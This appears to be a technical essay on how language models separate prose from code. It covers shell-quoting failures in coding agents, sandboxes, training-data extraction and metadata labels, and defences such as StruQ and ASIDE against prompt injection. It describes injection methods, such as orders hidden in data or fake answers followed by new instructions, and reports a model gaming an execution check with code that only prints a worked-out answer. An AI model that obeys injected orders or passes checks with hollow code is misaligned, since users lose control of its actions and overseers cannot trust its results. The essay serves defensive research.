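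Most models could adapt when told about the extra shell. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 solved all 56 tasks. But the adapted programs depended on the description being true. When run directly, the adapted programs from the six models that improved had success rates 29 to 64 points lower than programs written to run directly. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told to expect single quotes, 53 of its programs worked in single quotes and only 10 in double quotes.

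Advice on how to escape special characters helped middling models most. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 25 points, while Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained less than 2. Checking the programs beforehand with ShellCheck, a tool that finds mistakes in shell scripts, caught only about a third of those that were valid by themselves and failed only because of the extra shell.

Software could remove the loss completely by escaping the special characters before adding the outer quotation marks. All 448 programs then had the same outcome as when they ran directly. Saving each program to a temporary script and running the script worked equally well. Neither method repaired programs that were already wrong, and both require control of the step that adds the extra shell. A developer using someone else's remote service may not have that control, or even know that the shell is there.

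### Should software ever have to infer the boundary?

These results support a strict rule: software should never infer from the text itself which parts are prose and which are code. Parameterised queries, argument lists and automatic escaping all follow this rule. In each, the start and end of the data are fixed before the program reads any of it. Commit messages should clearly be handled this way too, since nobody needs a commit message to run anything.

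Much existing software relies on guesses instead. Another tool on docs.rs cleans up commit messages by removing code fences, introductions such as "Here is your commit message:" and surrounding quotation marks. A message that should start and end with quotation marks could lose them. The *g review* script in Fuchsia, a Google operating-system project, removes the fence around Gemini's JSON because, according to a comment in the script, the reply "seems to always come in a markdown block". A guess like this can work for a long time and then fail when a new model formats its replies differently.

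Applying the strict rule everywhere would mean giving up free-form shell access, which is much of what makes a coding agent useful. With a single line of Bash, an agent can combine programs in ways that no developer planned for. Some of those combinations need the same features that cause accidents. In this command, for instance, the substitution is deliberate:

```
git commit -m "Release $(cat VERSION)"
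```

A deliberate substitution reads the version number from a file and puts it in the message. The shell can't distinguish this from an accidental substitution, because the difference is what the author wanted.

*Fix/command injection shell*, Famous077's proposed change to Gemini CLI, would resolve the ambiguity by blocking both the faulty commit message about `is_idle` and the release command. Its check follows Bash's quoting rules, so it allows anything in single quotes but blocks `$(...)` and unescaped backticks in double quotes or outside quotation marks. For the commit message, the agent would get an error it could act on. Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* lists a request to let users configure Gemini CLI's block on command substitution, so that it is "not a hardcoded wall".

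Flutter's prompt instead tells the model not to use `$(...)` and two related notations. Instructions like this can reduce deliberate substitutions but are poorly suited to preventing accidental ones. A model can cause an accidental substitution by putting backticks around a function name, as it would in Markdown, and the prompt's list doesn't mention backticks.

A model must still judge where the text begins and ends when fixed operations, such as "write this text to this file", replace the shell. Li and colleagues tried such operations in a small pilot, and 11 of 36 programs failed, most often because the model copied the marks around the text in its instructions into the text itself. The software kept the text and the operation separate, but the model had already misplaced the text's boundary. A model may also keep calling tools it knows from training, as gpt-oss did with `apply_patch`.

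A reasonable compromise is to give text its own field whenever the software can identify it in advance, as with commit messages, file contents and database values, and to use the shell for everything else. When people type the input, an explicit switch such as Warp's shell mode can separate text from commands. The remaining shell commands are entirely code, so escaping can't make them safe, and their risk depends on what they can access.

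Sandboxes are the main way to limit that reach, but they are often optional. SC Media reported in 2025 that Gemini CLI could run commands in several kinds of sandbox but used none by default, although it displayed a permanent warning in red. The Mythic Society's losses occurred even though the agent was working in a separate Linux environment, because that environment still had access to the Windows drives. A sandbox also can't undo a sent email or a commit pushed to a shared server, so an agent allowed to send either one still needs a check before it does.

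## Which training signals improve the judgment?

Escaping and sandboxes can limit the damage from a mistake, but a model learns to tell prose from code during training. It first learns to predict ordinary text, then to follow instructions, and often learns from the results of running its own code. Developers can address mixed text at each stage by preserving its layout, marking what each part of an input is for, or rewarding commands that work.

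Marking has the clearest effect so far, but on the related skill of telling instructions from data. Experiments on the other signals have mostly measured how well models write programs or answer questions. These scores may depend on telling prose from code, but they don't show whether a model can find the exact point where one ends and the other begins.

### Layout in the training text

Much of a model's training text comes from web pages, where HTML tags often mark the code blocks. A program called an extractor converts each page to plain text, and it can remove the markup that shows which text is code.

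```python
def count_idle(accounts):
    total = 0
    for account in accounts:
        if is_idle(account.days):
            total += 1
    return total
```

An extractor that removes line breaks and indentation would produce this:

```
This counts idle accounts: def count_idle(accounts): total = 0 for account in accounts: if is_idle(account.days): total += 1 return total
```

Python would reject the code, and nothing in the line shows whether `return total` belongs inside the loop or after it. The line break that usually separates English from code is also missing, so a model trained on this page would not get that cue.

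*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three common extractors on the same web pages, chosen because they contained code. jusText keeps a block of text partly based on how many common words like "the" it contains, so it acts as a crude prose detector, and it often discarded the code. Trafilatura kept some of the code but flattened it, as in the example. Resiliparse also kept some and preserved more of the layout.

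The researchers then took a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 200 billion more. A quarter of the new text came from these pages and another quarter from source files. They tested the model on HumanEval, which supplies the start of a function and a description in English, and runs the completed function to see if it works. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

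| Extractor | Average of five languages | Python only |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| Trafilatura | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| None (general web text instead) | 22.5 | 28.1 |

Losing the code blocks seems to matter, since jusText did worst of the three extractors in all five languages. The evidence on indentation is weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that resiliparse has a small lead because it preserves white space, but Python, whose grammar depends on indentation, did better with trafilatura, including when they trained models from scratch (23.2% to 20.5%). The models may already have learned what Python looks like from the source files in the mix. The 7-billion-parameter runs were also too expensive to repeat, so some of these differences may be noise.

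Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, used a different kind of extractor. Lynx, a web browser that displays only text, arranges a page roughly as a reader would see it, so the code keeps its indentation. A language model, Phi-4, then removes menus and other clutter. The result was 133 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, about 4% of which contain a fenced code block. The researchers continued the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 30% mathematics, and compared their pages with earlier collections such as FineMath:

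| Coding test | FineMath | Nemotron-CC-Math |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 37.8 | 40.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| MBPP | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| MBPP+ | 29.2 | 43.5 |

The last row shows the paper's headline coding gain of 14.3 points. A general improvement at writing code can't explain it, because the FineMath model scored slightly higher on plain MBPP. The gains of 2 to 3 points on HumanEval are a better guide, but even those may not come from layout, since the collections also differ in which pages they include and how they were cleaned.

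Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured the layout more directly by having GPT-5.1 grade 100 pages all the collections shared. Their versions of the pages scored 3 out of 3 for preserving code, compared with 2.5 for FineMath and 1.75 for MegaMath, another collection. But the grader used Lynx's text as the original, so it couldn't detect anything Lynx had lost.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes applying the same method to web pages about programming, which produced 428 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used this collection three times, as the largest source of code in the first phase of training. The stated reason is that tutorials and forum answers place code beside the prose that explains it much more than source files do.

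Pages like these should also help models find the boundaries between prose and code, because they switch between the two every few lines. In the MixLID study of bilingual text, adding mixed examples made a model far better at labelling individual words. Separating prose from code is a similar problem, though the gain may not be as large.

Comments in source files also give a model practice at telling prose from code, and a parser can check exactly where each comment starts and stops. Developers could therefore favour heavily commented files in training. But most published comments are presumably accurate, so a model that sees more of them may also learn to trust them more, and false comments already mislead many models. A fair test would train two models on the same files, one with the comments and one without, then score both on finding comments and ignoring false ones.

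### Labels for whole documents

Developers can also tell a model where each document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put a line such as `URL: en.wikipedia.org` before every document during the first 90% of training. The model could use the line but wasn't trained to predict it. They left the line out for the last 10% so that the model would learn to work without it.

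In principle, a label giving a document's web address can largely settle whether the text is prose or code before the text begins. A model should start with a high P(code) after the address of a site that hosts source code, and with one close to zero after a newspaper's address.

The labels made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with labels averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, while a model trained without them needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Training needed to end with an unlabelled stretch, because a model that saw labels throughout scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions when the labels were missing, compared with 42.7% for a model that had never seen any.

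Gao and colleagues could also influence the finished model by putting a web address before a question. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This shows that a model can learn to treat a label as evidence about the text that follows. But none of the ten tests involves code, so the study doesn't show whether the labels help a model tell code from prose.

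Whether a label speeds up training depends partly on how detailed it is. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as it otherwise did after 100 billion, while quality ratings and labels for topic and format had no noticeable effect. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that those labels had been too coarse. A quality score with three possible values had no effect, but the same score on a scale about ten times as fine worked as well as the addresses. Labels drawn from 576 fixed combinations of topic and format did not reduce the training needed, while free-form descriptions reduced it by 20 billion tokens.

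A "prose" or "code" label would be coarser than any of these. It might still help, since prose and code differ much more than two grades of educational web page, but these experiments give little reason to expect it. A web address may be more informative than such a label, because it can distinguish a programming forum, which mixes prose and code, from a site that hosts only source files.

Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. This is closer to mode inference, since the model has to work out what kind of text it has just read. When the labels were free-form descriptions of topic and format, the model trained on 80 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But each description covers the whole document, so the model gets no practice at finding where one part ends.

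Labels may help least when the text is most ambiguous, as with a short input like `who am i` typed into a terminal. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with artificial languages in which labels during training improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. A likely reason is that a model trained with labels gets less practice at working without them, and only a long prompt contains enough evidence to make up for the missing label.

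### Training on one register at a time

Register labels can guide the choice of training text even if the model never sees them. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sorted web pages with the register classifier that Henriksson's team had released in 2024, then trained a separate model on each kind. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with repeats where a register had too little text. These are some of the average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning:

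| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |
| Hybrid pages, both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| Unsorted web pages | 45.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Information | 43.7% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The register of the training text affected both a model's average score and which skills it learned. The model trained on instructions did well on questions about handling physical objects and poorly on questions about the world in general.

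The most relevant result is that hybrid pages, which both instruct and inform, produced a better model than either register alone. Tutorials that combine prose with code might be especially good for training too, but this study can't test that. Its registers don't include source code, none of its tests involves programming, and the text was extracted with trafilatura, which probably flattened much of the code. The hybrid model also led by only about 2 points, with one training run for each register.

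### Marking instructions and data

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions. Applications also give it data, which is text it should process but not obey. In an email assistant, the user's request is an instruction and the emails are data, even if one of them contains an order. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an order in the data to make the model obey it.

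*StruQ* (2024) describes a defence that separates the prompt from the data with special tokens reserved as delimiters. The software removes any copies of these tokens from incoming data, so an attacker can't forge a boundary. The model then trains on examples that have instructions in both parts, with answers that follow only the instructions in the prompt.

StruQ's training examples contain only good answers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, cite a related defence, SecAlign, that uses preference training, in which each example has a good answer and a bad one. The good answer does what the user asked, and the bad one obeys the order in the data. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

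margin = log(new P(good) / old P(good)) − log(new P(bad) / old P(bad))

loss = −log sigmoid(β × margin)

"Old" refers to the model before this training, and β is a constant. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69 because the model hasn't changed yet, so the margin is 0. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the margin rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. Ordinary training on good answers also makes bad ones less likely, but only indirectly. Preference training targets a particular mistake, so developers need an example of it.

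With either method, the model looks up each token in a table before its first layer to get a list of numbers called an embedding. "Delete" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the word's role from the surrounding text.

Zverev and colleagues changed the embedding itself. In their method, ASIDE, the application labels each part of the input as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. For an embedding of two numbers, the rotation is:

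(x, y) → (−y, x)

Suppose "delete" has the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction, and this becomes (−1, 3) in data. The two vectors are at right angles because their dot product, 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3, is 0, and they have the same length, √10.

The rotation preserves the relations between words. Suppose "delete" has the embedding (3, 1) and "remove" has (2, 2). Their dot product, one measure of similarity, is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. In data, the embeddings become (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), and the dot product is (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 2, which is still 8. The two words are as similar in an email as in a request, so the model should be able to reuse most of what it has learned about them.

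Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, and ASIDE rotates them in pairs:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Rotating the embeddings adds no parameters, but a pretrained model has never processed rotated embeddings, so it needs further training. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 examples of everyday tasks, each with an instruction, some data and an answer. None of the examples contained attacks, so any resistance had to come from the rotation rather than from training to refuse them.

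### How well the rotation works

The main test was SEP, a measure of separation from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. Into each pair, the test inserts an unrelated instruction, once among the instructions and once in the data. A particular word or phrase in the answer shows whether the model obeyed it. The two scores are:

utility = share of inserted instructions that the model obeys among the instructions

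separation = of those, the share that it doesn't obey in the data

If a model obeys 60 of 100 inserted instructions when they appear where instructions belong, and also obeys 12 of those 60 when they appear in the data, its utility is 60% and its separation is 80%. A model that rarely obeys anything could also have high separation, so readers need to consider both scores.

Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with a model that had the same training but ordinary embeddings. That model had some protection from reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data, but it lacked StruQ's training on misplaced instructions.

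| Model | Separation, delimiters only | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, delimiters only | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

In these four models, separation rose by 12 to 26 points with no loss of utility. Two other models did lose utility. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44 points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to a brittle test, because Mistral's score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the quality of answers, rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, and its AlpacaEval score fell too, so the claim that ASIDE does not reduce utility is too strong.

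Of eight rotation angles tested on Qwen3 8B, from 22.5 to 180 degrees, 90 degrees gave the highest separation. An older method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each data embedding instead of rotating it, and it didn't consistently improve on delimiters alone.

Two further experiments looked inside the models. With ordinary embeddings, a probe could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens only after several layers. With ASIDE, it could do so perfectly from the start, which is unsurprising given the rotation. The second experiment is more informative. When the researchers removed the rotation from instructions inserted in the data, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the model does use the rotation. This could be valuable if models otherwise judge a text's role more by its style than by its tags, as role probes suggest.

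ASIDE also reduced prompt injection, though unevenly. On StruQ's attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% when the injected instruction came at the end of the data. When it came both before and after the data, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%, and for Llama 2 7B it rose. These attacks can work without forged delimiters. One adds a fake answer to the user's question and then a new instruction, all in ordinary text.

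### Why instructions and data are a different distinction

ASIDE's success doesn't show that models would get better at telling prose from code. Both prose and code can be instructions, and both can be data:

| | To carry out | To process |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Summarise the attached file" | A customer's complaint |
| Code | `git status`, typed for an agent to run | `accounts.py`, attached for review |

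If a user attached `accounts.py`, ASIDE would rotate every token in it by the same angle, including the English comment about deleting accounts, the SQL command and the Python around them. The rotation would help the model avoid obeying the comment, but it wouldn't mark where the comment ends. In the request "Run `git status` and explain the result", ASIDE would rotate nothing, so the model would have to find the command by itself.

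One of the attack tests combines the two distinctions by hiding orders in snippets of code. ASIDE lowered the average success rate of these attacks from 15.3% to 8.8%, compared with a drop from 14.7% to 4.9% in ordinary text. The smaller improvement in code might mean that orders there are harder to ignore, but a model can ignore them just by treating the whole snippet as data, without detecting that they are in English.

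Agents often have to act on data as well. For example, an agent asked to install a program by following its README file has to run the commands in that file, even though they came from outside. Zverev and colleagues limited their study to single exchanges in which each part of the input has a fixed role, so it doesn't cover this case.

A developer could try using additional rotations to mark more than two roles, with one for prose and another for code, since a parser can label every comment and string in a valid source file. But a chat message or a line in a terminal has no such labels, and any program that supplied them would already have judged whether the text was prose or code.

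### Learning when to write code

Feedback from use can teach a model whether to answer in code or in text. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to advise larger models on this choice. In a 2024 study, some of the same researchers had found no single prompt that steered models well between the two. The small model reads the larger model's answer, then either accepts it or recommends another attempt, perhaps with a different method or a better program.

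The researchers had GPT-4o play both parts in conversations about 28 kinds of puzzle and calculation. They kept about 12,000 conversations that ended in a correct answer and trained the adviser to imitate them. A conversation could end correctly whether it went straight to code or wasted a round on text first, so the adviser got contradictory examples of how to begin. The researchers therefore gave the last two rounds of each conversation twice the weight.

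They then used DPO on 5,500 pairs of recommendations. To decide which of two was better, they let the conversation continue from each and scored the outcomes:

- a correct answer in round i scores 15 − i
- a wrong answer in round i scores −i
- a recommendation that leads to further rounds gets the average score of the next recommendations tried after it

Suppose recommending code in round 1 leads to two possible endings in round 2, one correct and one wrong. They score 13 and −2, and average 5.5. If recommending text leads to wrong answers in rounds 2 and 3, the average is −2.5. The gap is 8 points, and the researchers kept any pair with a gap above 2, so the adviser would learn to prefer code here.

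Under this rule, a wrong answer scores −2 in round 2 and −5 in round 5, so the adviser could learn to give up early. To prevent that, the researchers used only pairs in which at least one recommendation had a positive score.

They tested the adviser with GPT-4o on the same 28 kinds of task and 9 new ones. Each score is a percentage of the best result that any method achieved on the task, averaged over all 37:

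| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with only the question | 53.3 |
| OpenAI's Code Interpreter | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o advising itself, with hints | 74.8 |
| A trained adviser that chooses once, at the start | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer before DPO | 79.1 |
| CodeSteer | 86.4 |

CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's score from 34.5 to 81.3 on the new tasks alone, so the adviser hadn't just memorised which tasks suit code. But across all tasks, GPT-4o gained 21.5 of the 33.1 points by advising itself, with no extra training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several attempts and good hints.

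Results on individual tasks show that CodeSteer chose sensibly between code and text. With its advice, GPT-4o's success rate at multiplying numbers rose from 11% to 95%, close to the 100% it achieved when it always used code. On questions about dates, always using code lowered the success rate from 90% to 72%, but with CodeSteer it was 87%. The advice also raised the average scores of three other models on five tasks, though GPT-3.5 fell from 25% to 9% on one of them.

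CodeSteer's scores come closer to measuring the prose/code judgment than the pretraining studies' scores do, because its adviser explicitly chooses between prose and code. But the adviser chooses a method for the whole problem, and other software extracts the code from the answer and runs it, so the scores don't show how precisely the larger model marked where the code began.

### What an execution reward misses

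In the CodeSteer project, the larger model sometimes worked out an answer itself and wrote a few lines of code that only printed it. Such a program runs without errors even if the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues added a script that checks for loops, searches and similar features, and reports to the adviser when a program seems too simple for the task. Without the script, the overall score fell from 86.4 to 77.3.

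The same problem affects reinforcement learning with a live interpreter. The model attempts a task several times, and software runs each attempt and gives it a reward. A common version makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The simplest reward is 1 if the code runs without an error and 0 if it doesn't.

Take the commit message "Fix `is_idle` for new accounts", in which Bash treats the backticks as a command if the message is in double quotes. Four attempts might go like this:

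| How the model passes the message | Does the command succeed? | Is the message right? | Reward for running | Reward for the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In double quotes | Yes | No, the function's name is missing | 1 | 0 |
| In single quotes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| In a file | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| With the closing quotation mark missing | No | No message | 0 | 0 |

If attempts are rewarded for running, the average reward is 0.75. The attempt with double quotes gets 1, which is above average, so training makes this mistake more likely. If the reward depends on the stored message instead, the average is 0.5 and the same attempt gets 0, so training makes the mistake less likely. Errors like this aren't rare, since many of the failed runs in QuoteBench also reported success.

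Checking a command's result is better than checking for errors, but the check has to cover side effects too. A test that looks only for a correct commit message would give a full score to a command that also deleted a folder. Comparing the whole project before and after would detect the deletion, but not an email that the command sent.

An interpreter also doesn't check the prose in a program, so a function with a false comment gets the same reward as one with a true comment. The reward doesn't train a model to write accurate comments or to disregard inaccurate ones, except when a comment leads it to write code that fails.

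Whether the reward teaches a model to separate prose from code depends on the software that extracts the code. If the software searches a reply for anything resembling a program, a model can put explanations in the wrong place and still get the full reward. It may then fail in an application with a stricter parser. Training with the strict parser would penalise those mistakes, but a model that fails every time gets no useful signal, because all its attempts receive the same reward.

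Finally, a reward for successful execution suits only tasks in which the agent should run something. If a user asks what `rm -rf /` does, the agent should explain the command, but an agent trained only on tasks that require running a command has had no practice at explaining one instead. Developers can include tasks in which running anything earns a reward of 0, such as those involving questions about commands, tutorials that warn against them, or logs that contain them.
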